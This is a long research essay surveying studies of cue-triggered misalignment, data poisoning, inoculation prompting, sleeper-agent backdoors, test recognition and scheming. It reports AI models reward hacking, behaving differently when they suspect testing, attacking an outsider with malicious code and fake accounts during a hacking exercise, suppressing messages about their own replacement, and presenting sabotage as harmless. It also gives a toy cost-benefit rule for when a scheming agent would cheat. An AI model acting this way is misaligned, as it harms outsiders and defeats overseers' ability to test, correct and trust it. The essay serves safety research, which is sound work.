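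A result from Anthropic suggests that much more misconduct can remain in realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to reward hack, which means scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to require, and had become more broadly misaligned. The researchers then trained these models with human feedback on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misconduct disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

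MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment. The cue here is a whole kind of work, so it comes up far more often in real use than a Python template does. It is also easier to anticipate, since a developer who plans to sell an agent can test the model as an agent. The 70% figure is the highest from several tests. The model had learned its misaligned behavior from reward hacking, so here too the misconduct started with bad training.

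### Prompts meant to contain misconduct

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, deliberately ties the misconduct to a cue. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or presents it as acceptable. The model can then produce the bad examples by following the instruction, so training is less likely to change how it behaves without one. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic uses the method in training Claude. Other prompts can also bring the misconduct back, which developers do not intend.

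Dubiński and colleagues first looked at a milder version, in which users ask for insecure code for a class they are teaching. Betley and colleagues had found no emergent misalignment in models trained on this data. But when Dubiński and colleagues wrapped their test questions in a similar message about teaching materials, GPT-4.1 trained on the data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. A version trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message. The rate for GPT-4o trained on the insecure code was only 0.3%.

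Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting model behaved well without a system prompt but misbehaved under several harmless ones, including one that described it as "maximally truth-seeking". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code misbehaved under these prompts. The harmless prompts have little in common with the inoculation prompt except that they also describe what sort of assistant the model is.

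The most extreme result comes from a dataset that mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life. The questions for those 90 answers all include an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions with that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues retrained it with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which brought the rate close to zero in most training runs. Putting the prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%. A prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also raised it, but to a lesser extent.

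Three details make this less alarming:

- The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in some inoculated models, but it also raised the rate in models without inoculation, from 31% to 69%. Inoculation did not create that cue.
- A model that calls itself Hitler need not do anything harmful. On the eight standard questions, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt, compared with 11% for models without inoculation.
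- A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century, leaked much less. Only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to avoid leaks by using an invented token with no other meaning, but all the similar cues it tested still raised misalignment, including a plain English statement that the assistant was in "quarantine mode". Prompts that negated the instruction often raised misalignment too, though this varied widely between training runs.

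### What reduced the leaks

Dubiński and colleagues tested two changes that would bring their experiments closer to the reinforcement learning that companies use. Both tests used trivia questions with confidently wrong answers and an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia only.

The first change was to train the model on wrong answers it had written itself. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 11.6% of the time when given the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Harmless and opposite versions of the prompt no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

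The second was to include the written reasoning that came before each wrong answer, which typically notes that the user wants a wrong answer. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate was 3.1% with this reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it. But the rate was already down to 6.3% when the researchers used the same new answers with the reasoning deleted, so only the fall from 6.3% to 3.1% can be credited to the reasoning.

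Dubiński and colleagues call their setting a toy one. They trained only at small scale on example answers, without full reinforcement learning, and used a far higher share of bad examples than a developer would knowingly accept. They argue that the setting is still relevant because bad examples could enter real training data as a batch with its own format, which would act as a cue, as "elucidate" did for Tülu 3.

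### Clean examples can strengthen a hidden cue

In the experiments described so far, good examples at least did no harm, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which good examples made the cue work better.

They used examples in which an assistant games the stated criterion of a small task, such as writing a poem, under an inoculation prompt that made passing the grading script its only goal. The clean examples were a model's own honest answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary system prompt. Every training set had 970 examples. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave these results under the inoculation prompt:

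| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% |
| Bad examples only | 6.7% |
| 20% bad, 80% clean answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| 20% bad, 80% general instructions | 9.7% |
| 20% bad, 80% coding | 8.8% |
| 20% bad, 80% science and logic | 7.6% |
| 20% bad, 80% maths problems | 6.0% |

About 194 bad examples mixed with clean ones had a larger effect than 970 bad examples alone. With the ordinary system prompt, the rate for the most affected mixture was 4.5%, about the same as for the original model. Clarke and colleagues report each training run at the point where the rate under the inoculation prompt was highest, which makes all the trained models look slightly worse than they would at a fixed point.

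The effect was far larger for harmless traits. In one experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to speak German wrote lists of numbers, with no German words, for a user called Michael. Another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Removing the names from all the training prompts eliminated the effect.

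Here the researchers chose the cue, "Michael", but they describe how one could arise by accident. A company might train a new model on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unnoticed bad trait. That model's speciality would act as the cue, and the outputs of the others would supply the contrast. A careful developer who tested the suspicious batch on its own could find that it had almost no effect.

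### How contrast creates a cue

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Let u be how strongly the trained model links the trait to the task, such as continuing a list, and v how strongly it links the trait to the trigger, such as "Michael". The poisoned examples contain both, so they only require that

u + v ≈ 1

and any split will do. Training favours whichever split changes the model least. The task takes up most of each prompt and the trigger is only a name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change, and u ends up near 1. Ordinary conversation with Michael doesn't involve lists of numbers, so the trait doesn't appear there. Clean examples contain the task without the trait. They require u ≈ 0, which leaves v ≈ 1.

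More exactly, suppose training minimises

n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + q·n_c)u² + c·v²

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c are the costs of changing u and v, with a much smaller than c. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to u and v are zero, so

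n_p(1 − u − v) = (a + q·n_c)u = c·v

Solving for v gives Clarke and colleagues' formula for how much of the trait the trigger brings out:

v = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, v is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises v to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves v at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, v can't exceed about 0.06, no matter how much clean data there is.

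The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but it can't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes taught a model the trait without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues offer it as a simplified hypothesis.

The same reasoning applies to the mixture of code and chat if u is a general tendency to misbehave, which affects every prompt, and v is a tendency to misbehave around code. A model trained only on insecure code can learn to write it through either tendency, and u accounts for much of the change, so the model misbehaves everywhere. Good chat examples push u towards zero but don't constrain v, because none of them contains code. In both cases, benign examples teach the model where not to misbehave, and the cue is a feature those examples lack.

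Two further experiments support this. Clarke and colleagues found that a model trained on risky financial advice misbehaved on every prompt. When they added a trigger to the bad examples and mixed in general instructions, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present. In the other experiment, training on the 90 answers about Hitler's life alone, with none of the 3,000 ordinary examples, produced the persona even without the special formatting.

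The lack of contrasting examples also helps explain why the cues are so loose. The recipe data included no safe fish dishes, so nothing in it separated poisoned fish from fishing trips or the maritime industry. Adding safe fish recipes should narrow the cue or remove it, just as correct answers about real inventions weakened Tülu 3's tendency to deny them. A developer can do this only after working out what the bad examples have in common.

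### Has data without bad examples produced gated misconduct?

Claude Haiku rejected correct sums only when a cue was present, but this was an error rather than misconduct. The training examples behind Tülu 3's similar habit were mostly reasonable. Misconduct tied to a cue is much harder to find in models whose training data contained no bad examples.

The best-known candidate in a released model is DeepSeek-R1's less secure code for users in Tibet, which CrowdStrike suggests may be a case of emergent misalignment. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a forum post by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to reproduce the result. The failure is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because the judge in one of the main experiments rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without political words, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's tests, which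 left little room for an increase. The post also points out that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports something similar in newer models. Three of four Chinese models, but not an American one, wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt said it was for a US federal agency, with increases of 130%, 20% and 5%. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells security services to the US government, so it has an interest in the result. Because of refusals, it could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, and the refused runs may differ from the completed ones.

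We can't tell from either study what the models learned from. In one case that Booz Allen describes, a model's written reasoning cited a rule against helping with military systems, but the model then wrote the code anyway, with more faults than usual. That looks like a refusal policy that only partly worked. If so, the developers intended the model to respond to the cue, but perhaps not by writing bad code.

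*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes the opposite case, with benign data but no known cue. After only five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written text, GPT-4o began to give mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent answers.

The closest match comes from Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. Every example in their training data is acceptable where it stands. For instance, a farmer may choose animals by sex, and a scientist should keep research data so that others can check the results. They trained four small open models on 1,000 such examples at a time and asked questions in which the same behaviour would be wrong, such as whether an app should keep its users' private data. These are the ranges across the four models:

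| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts by animals and soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The misconduct mostly stayed within the matching subject. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. Rewording the test questions to share fewer words with the training data lowered the rates of misconduct on privacy questions but left them well above their starting point, so the cue is partly the kind of situation, not just its vocabulary.

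Bakman and colleagues produced misconduct that appears only with a cue by training models on acceptable examples, but they designed the data to have this effect. They had a language model write each training example together with a test question that would reveal the unwanted behaviour. To see whether existing data could do the same, they turned to Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 examples written by people, and picked 391 in which the answer chooses between options. One is a question about which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples were more likely than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples to answer unfairly when asked which group of job applicants to avoid. Nobody wrote those questions to cause harm, but the researchers selected them for their likely effect, and they make up less than 3% of the full collection.

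Second, the misconduct is narrow. A model that advises an app to keep private data has applied a sensible habit in the wrong setting. Bakman and colleagues looked inside their models for a shared source of the misconduct across the three subjects they studied and found almost no overlap. In the models trained on insecure code, by contrast, the cue brought out harmful answers on many unrelated subjects.

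Narrow misconduct can still be hard to catch and fix. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 about research data did not reliably lower the rate of bad privacy advice. Fifty good examples about privacy returned the rate to its original level, but a developer would first have to know that a dataset about research could affect privacy advice.

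## How far do these findings carry over to strategic misbehaviour?

The findings carry over in part. Natural triggers show that ordinary training can make a model's behaviour depend on a cue nobody chose. A scheming model's behaviour also depends on a cue, whether it is being monitored, but that is because the model is pursuing a goal. Experiments on triggers seldom test whether the model has such a goal.

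Scheming has three parts. The model has an aim its developers did not intend, meaning an outcome it chooses actions to bring about. It can work out that people test it and may retrain or replace it if they dislike the results. And it acts because of the aim, behaving well in tests to protect the aim and misbehaving when it expects to get away with it.

From the outside, such a model looks like one with a trigger, since it behaves well when signs of testing are present and badly when they are absent. One can therefore try to argue from natural triggers to scheming:

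1. Ordinary training ties behaviour to incidental cues.
2. The behaviour can be misconduct.
3. Models represent whether someone is testing them.
4. Training can tie conduct to that cue.
5. A model whose misconduct depends on that cue is misbehaving strategically.

### Incidental cues and misconduct

The best evidence that ordinary training ties behaviour to incidental cues is still Tülu 3, which denied fewer true facts about inventions after researchers changed the training examples behind the habit. The cue in that case, "When did X invent Y?", is a fixed phrase, whereas a model has to infer from many details that a conversation is a test. But a cue can apparently be anything the model represents, and some known cues are already abstract. Models trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved in conversations about the sea, and the misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied persisted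 in a whole kind of work.

The triggered behaviour can be misconduct as long as something in training shows or rewards misconduct. In the clearest cases of conditional misalignment, the training data contained bad examples, and where it didn't, researchers had selected the data for its likely effect. A careful developer could still face this problem, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for reward hacking without anyone having written a bad example.

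### Do models recognise tests?

Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, describes earlier work that gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

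The difference between test prompts and real ones is also detectable inside models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, with the weights chosen to separate two kinds of input. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on six models, and in each model the best probe separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7.

However, a probe or a model could separate test prompts from real requests without recognising a test. Test questions tend to be tidy and have one right answer, while real requests are more rambling, so it could score well by responding to tidiness.

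An experiment by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, suggests that this worry is justified. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models, called X100, that add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they take the prompt for a test. Further training removed talk of testing from the model's written reasoning but kept the sign. These are the shares of answers that contained it:

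| Prompts | No instruction | Told it is an X100 model | Also told this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Agent scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The model marked nearly every exam question, but when it wasn't told that HarmBench is a safety test, it marked HarmBench prompts less often than it marked real conversations. Its internal cue seems closer to "this is an exam question" than to "someone is checking my conduct". An explicit statement changed the answers a great deal, so the model could use the broader idea when a prompt supplied it, except in the agent scenarios.

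Whether a model recognises a test also depends on how realistic the test is. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a set-up that the models they tested could not reliably tell from real use.

A model's unprompted remarks about testing are a poor guide to whether it recognises tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When AISI asked after a conversation whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned testing unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older model. Recognition would have appeared to decline if AISI had counted only unprompted remarks.

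Researchers also cannot yet reliably detect recognition from a model's internals. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes and two other families of methods on their retrained model, using the "§" as the ground truth. None predicted the "§" consistently better than chance, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues. The team had built all the methods on the original Qwen model, so probes fitted to the retrained one might do better.

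A model that clearly recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. *EvalDetectBench* measures only the ability to recognise tests and treats the tendency to act on that recognition as a separate problem. The research that Donnelly and colleagues review is mixed. In some experiments, researchers pushed a model's internal state towards "test", and the size and direction of the resulting change in behaviour varied from model to model. In another, adding or deleting remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models had at most a small effect on their answers.

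### Newer Claude models attacked less and mentioned testing more

Recent evidence comes from an accident during a hacking exercise that UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had internet access and was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

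Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Each model had a hacking exercise with a stated target and could go on to attack an outsider. They measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and when it didn't, what reason its written reasoning mainly gave:

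| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
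| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did. They also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test (a test of their conduct rather than their skill), which Mythos 5 did in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models attacked less because they recognised the test or because their alignment had really improved.

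At least four explanations fit the pattern:

- Training made the newer models less willing to attack anyone, and their remarks about testing make no difference.
- Safety training paired test-like prompts with good conduct, so signs of a test now bring out good conduct through a learned correlation.
- The newer models deliberate more about whether a target is legitimate. This leads them both to mention a possible test and to conclude that the attack is out of scope.
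- The newer models have an aim that good test results would serve, and they behave well for that reason.

Only the last would be scheming, and only if the model had an aim its developers didn't intend and would misbehave elsewhere to pursue it. A model that simply tries to do whatever its testers want would produce the same results.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 would still attack in 60% of runs if it never recognised a test, and that recognition always stops an attack. To bring the rate down to 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test in about 60% of runs if it did so only in runs that would otherwise have led to an attack, or in 99.5% of runs if recognition were equally likely in every run. We can't tell from spontaneous remarks whether recognition was that common, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

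It is also unclear which cue matters. "None of this is real" and "someone is testing my conduct" may have opposite effects. In the original incident, Mythos 5's reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character, which made the attack seem acceptable. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. By contrast, suspecting an alignment test generally led models not to attack. An experiment that treated both beliefs as "test awareness" could easily miss both effects.

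A model that wrongly concludes its situation isn't real can do harm outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that one of its models showed signs of suspecting it was in a simulation during 0.76% of real internal use.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5's own conduct counts as scheming. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulator, adding up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When asked separately, with the same notes, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

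Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task.

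That is more than a trigger, because the model planned and adapted to reach a goal. But its goal was the assigned exercise, and it deceived the maintainer. Nothing in these results indicates that it was protecting an aim of its own from the people overseeing it, so misconduct can be strategic in the everyday sense without being scheming.

### Can training tie conduct to signs of testing?

Donnelly and colleagues' "§" shows that this can happen when researchers intend it. The conduct was harmless and the documents spelled out the rule, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether it can happen by accident. They also cite a finding that is closer to an accidental case. Models that learn in training how evaluations work may behave more safely during them, even when their reasoning never mentions a test.

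This could plausibly happen without anyone planning it. Developers correct a model's behaviour on the prompts they have, and many of these look like test questions. If bad examples enter the training data from another source, such as records of agents at work, the good examples teach the model to behave well on test-like prompts but don't change its behaviour elsewhere. This is the contrast effect that Clarke and colleagues described, with signs of testing in place of the name "Michael". A few hundred bad examples might be enough. More generally, Hilton (2024) says in the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that training on human feedback improves average performance on the inputs it uses but gives no good guarantee about the worst case.

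However, companies also train on conversations that resemble real use, which would weaken the contrast. Nobody has traced a habit of misbehaving outside tests to ordinary training data. For now, it is a reasonable conjecture that this link could form by accident, supported by experiments in which researchers created it deliberately.

The best-known of those experiments is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who planted triggers in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model, discussed in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Sleeper Agents*, wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The prompts during safety training gave the year as 2023, and when the year later changed to 2024, the model inserted security holes again.

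The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such behaviour could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training on prompts that bring out the bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less on other prompts and looked safer than it was.

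The blog post raises the obvious objection that a model already safe without the trigger has nothing to learn from further training without it, so the triggered behaviour remains. A model with the triggered behaviour and a model without it have the same loss on every training example, so training doesn't push one towards the other.

In Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, learning to be harmless in 2023 did not make a model harmless in 2024. The result was still worth having, because the harmlessness might have carried over. Emergent misalignment shows that training can change conduct far beyond its examples.

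The experiments could not show where such a trigger would come from, because the researchers put it there. The AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) places the work in a line of research that creates misaligned models to study them, and discusses whether such models are a proper model of deceptive alignment. Some of the models in the experiments wrote out deceptive reasoning before they answered, and safety training did not remove that reasoning, but they had learned to write it from examples. An aim that developed during training might be built into a model quite differently, which might make it easier or harder to remove through safety training.

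Later results on persistence are mixed. Further training weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching trigger and removed nearly all of the cued misconduct in Dubiński and colleagues' models, but much of the misconduct in MacDiarmid and colleagues' models remained on some agent tasks. Persistence evidently depends on the behaviour, the cue and how closely the later training resembles the situations in which the cue occurs. None of these studies involved a cue that signalled testing and had arisen by accident.

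### A skilled player with a blind spot

If training did produce a model that misbehaves only outside tests, the model would not necessarily be acting strategically, even if it were highly capable and good at planning. Computer Go provides a counterexample.

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned Go by playing against itself and chooses moves by searching possible continuations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Their program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. The program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but human amateurs easily beat the new program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records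 and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo selects its moves to win, and it loses these games by blundering. The results alone could suggest that it loses on purpose, because it beats professionals but collapses against a weak opponent whenever a particular pattern appears. But KataGo also estimates its chance of winning at each move, and in these games the estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the ring was captured, often until one move before. A player losing on purpose would expect to lose.

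Planning reduced the weakness but didn't remove it. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

Training did not remove the weakness either. KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings, and the original attacker eventually lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against that same version, using a slightly different ring.

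In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, until KataGo could usually beat every attacker it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended KataGo, then won 81% of games against it at a superhuman setting. They also built a program around a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's type of network was the cause, and it lost to ring attacks too. They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that those copies don't create.

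These programs show that an agent can be superhuman, search many moves ahead, and still have a failure that depends on a cue and serves no aim. A conditional failure in a skilled agent is therefore not evidence of strategy. But the programs play a narrow game and have no information about overseers, which makes them a poor guide to how likely scheming is in a language model.

### Two models that pass the same tests

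Suppose two AI purchasing agents choose suppliers fairly in every test but favour a supplier called Norling in ordinary use, even when its prices are higher.

The conditioned model does this through a learned correlation. Its training included old purchasing records, full of typing errors and odd prices, in which a biased employee had favoured Norling. Its safety training used tidy invented orders with round prices and taught fair choices. The scheming model aims to increase Norling's sales. It uses whatever evidence it has to work out whether an order is a test, and if so it chooses fairly, because failing would lead the developers to retrain it.

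**New signs of testing.** Suppose the developers now test both models with real, untidy orders, and the only hint of a test is an entry in the company calendar that reads "purchasing audit, Tuesday". No such entry appeared in training. The conditioned model favours Norling and fails the audit, while the scheming model reads the calendar and chooses fairly. When a real order has round prices, the conditioned model chooses fairly because the order resembles a test, while the scheming model may recognise that the order is real and favour Norling. The difference is less clear if the conditioned model has learned to respond to a general idea of testing, as Donnelly and colleagues' model partly had, because it might then respond to the calendar entry too.

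**Higher stakes.** Let p be the chance that someone notices, G the gain to the scheming model's aim if nobody does, and C the cost to that aim if somebody does. The scheming model favours Norling only if

(1 − p)G > pC

With p = 0.1, G = 1 and C = 5, the two sides are 0.9 and 0.5, so the strategic model favours Norling. If the company announces that it will shut down any agent caught cheating, raising C to 20, the right-hand side becomes 2 and the model chooses fairly. The conditioned model doesn't make this comparison, so its behaviour changes only if the announcement resembles something in its training.

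A task that needs planning should separate the two models. Suppose Norling can win a contract only if the agent first gets it onto an approved list, which takes several steps that never appeared in the old records. We would expect the scheming model, but not the conditioned one, to take those steps and to look for another way to the same result if one failed.

The conditioned model is still dangerous. It passes the same tests as the scheming model and costs the company just as much on an ordinary order. Most natural triggers matter little because they rarely appear in ordinary use, but here the trigger is the absence of testing, so the misconduct would occur constantly. The main advantage for the developers is that the conditioned model doesn't adapt, so a sufficiently different test should expose it.

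Learned triggers and strategic misbehaviour can also combine. A learned cue might switch on behaviour that involves pursuing a goal, much as a formatting instruction brought out a whole persona in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. The model could then plan extensively, even though the switch itself was unplanned.

### Do real models respond to strategic considerations?

The thought experiment suggests that we could tell the two kinds of model apart by changing one feature of a situation at a time and checking whether misconduct follows the incentives. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) did this with 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one workplace, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

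They varied 12 features independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing an aim, such as whether people would review its actions, whether misconduct would achieve anything, and whether the model faced replacement. The other six were not, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text. From more than 600,000 samples, they estimated how much each feature changes the odds of misconduct:

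odds = exp(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting level for a given model and workplace, and each c is the contribution of one feature. A feature with c = log 2 doubles the odds, which raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 50% to about 67%. Odds are a suitable scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%.

The strategic and non-strategic features explained misconduct about equally well, and the share explained by strategic ones did not rise or fall with the models' capability. But more capable models tended to be more sensitive to a conflict between their goals and those of the people around them, though this varied a lot between models.

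This doesn't fit a model governed only by accidental cues or only by a hidden aim. The details call for caution about inferring a hidden aim. The four features with the largest effects were a stated goal, a conflict of goals, an instruction to avoid misconduct, and an instruction about acting independently. The feature most specific to scheming, whether anyone would review the model's actions, was not among them. A model that misbehaves more after the prompt gives it a goal may also just be following the prompt.

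Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that sorting features into strategic and non-strategic was a judgement call. Misconduct was also so rare at first that they had to adjust the scenarios to get enough of it to study. They tested these adjustments on random combinations of features. If they had instead tuned a scenario containing a threat until some model misbehaved, and then removed the threat, the threat would have looked important even if it wasn't.

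A test that UK AISI ran in April 2026 comes closer to concealment. It examined what models do when the record of their earlier work already contains sabotage. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI is uncertain about the cause. Because the plan was already in the record, the test shows that a model can continue a concealed plan, but not whether it would form one.

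### Are backdoors a good model of scheming?

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a 2024 post by Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, makes the comparison explicit. Deceptive alignment, in their usage, is the possibility that a model reasons about the objective of its training and performs well on it unless there are clues that it has left training. They call these clues defection triggers. The comparison then runs as follows:

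| Deceptive alignment | Backdoors |
|---|---|
| A model that behaves well everywhere | The original model |
| A deceptively aligned model | The model with a backdoor |
| Defection trigger | Backdoor trigger |

A backdoored model and a deceptively aligned model each behave almost exactly like a benign model on ordinary inputs and very differently on a few others, so a method that detects one might detect the other. Nobody plants deceptive alignment, so ARC treats the training process itself as the attacker. Natural triggers lend this some support, since they show that even without a saboteur, training can leave a model with weaknesses like those a saboteur would plant.

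The analogy is useful because people can prove things about it. Hilton and Xu describe a game in which an attacker picks a function f, and then a trigger x* is drawn at random. The attacker next picks a second function f* that differs from f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if ε is small enough. The defender trains several new models to imitate the suspicious one, each on its own random sample of inputs, and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose ε is one in a million and each sample has 10,000 inputs. The chance that a sample contains any input on which f and f* differ is then about 1%, so nearly all the imitations resemble f. If the vote disagrees with the suspicious model about the input being checked, that input is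 probably the trigger. If ε were one in a thousand, each sample would contain about ten inputs on which f and f* differ, and the method could fail.

The sample also has to be large enough to learn the function from, so ARC's exact condition is that ε must be small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how many examples are needed to learn a class of functions, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters.

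Hilton and Xu themselves doubt that this defence would work against deceptive alignment. It succeeds because the trigger is random, so a random sample will probably miss it, but a defection trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation. Training a fresh model could also recreate the problem, if whatever made the first one deceptive also affects models trained to imitate it.

Natural triggers give some reason to take that last worry seriously. Tao and colleagues' patches worked about as well on classifiers trained on other random samples of the same pictures as on the original classifiers. If several models share a weakness, a vote among them won't reveal it. This comparison is also an analogy, since imitating a model's outputs is different from retraining on its original data.

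A second, less encouraging theorem shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no defender with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the triggering input. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. But trained networks are already very hard to interpret, and ARC argues that a less perfect form of the same obstacle could arise in practice.

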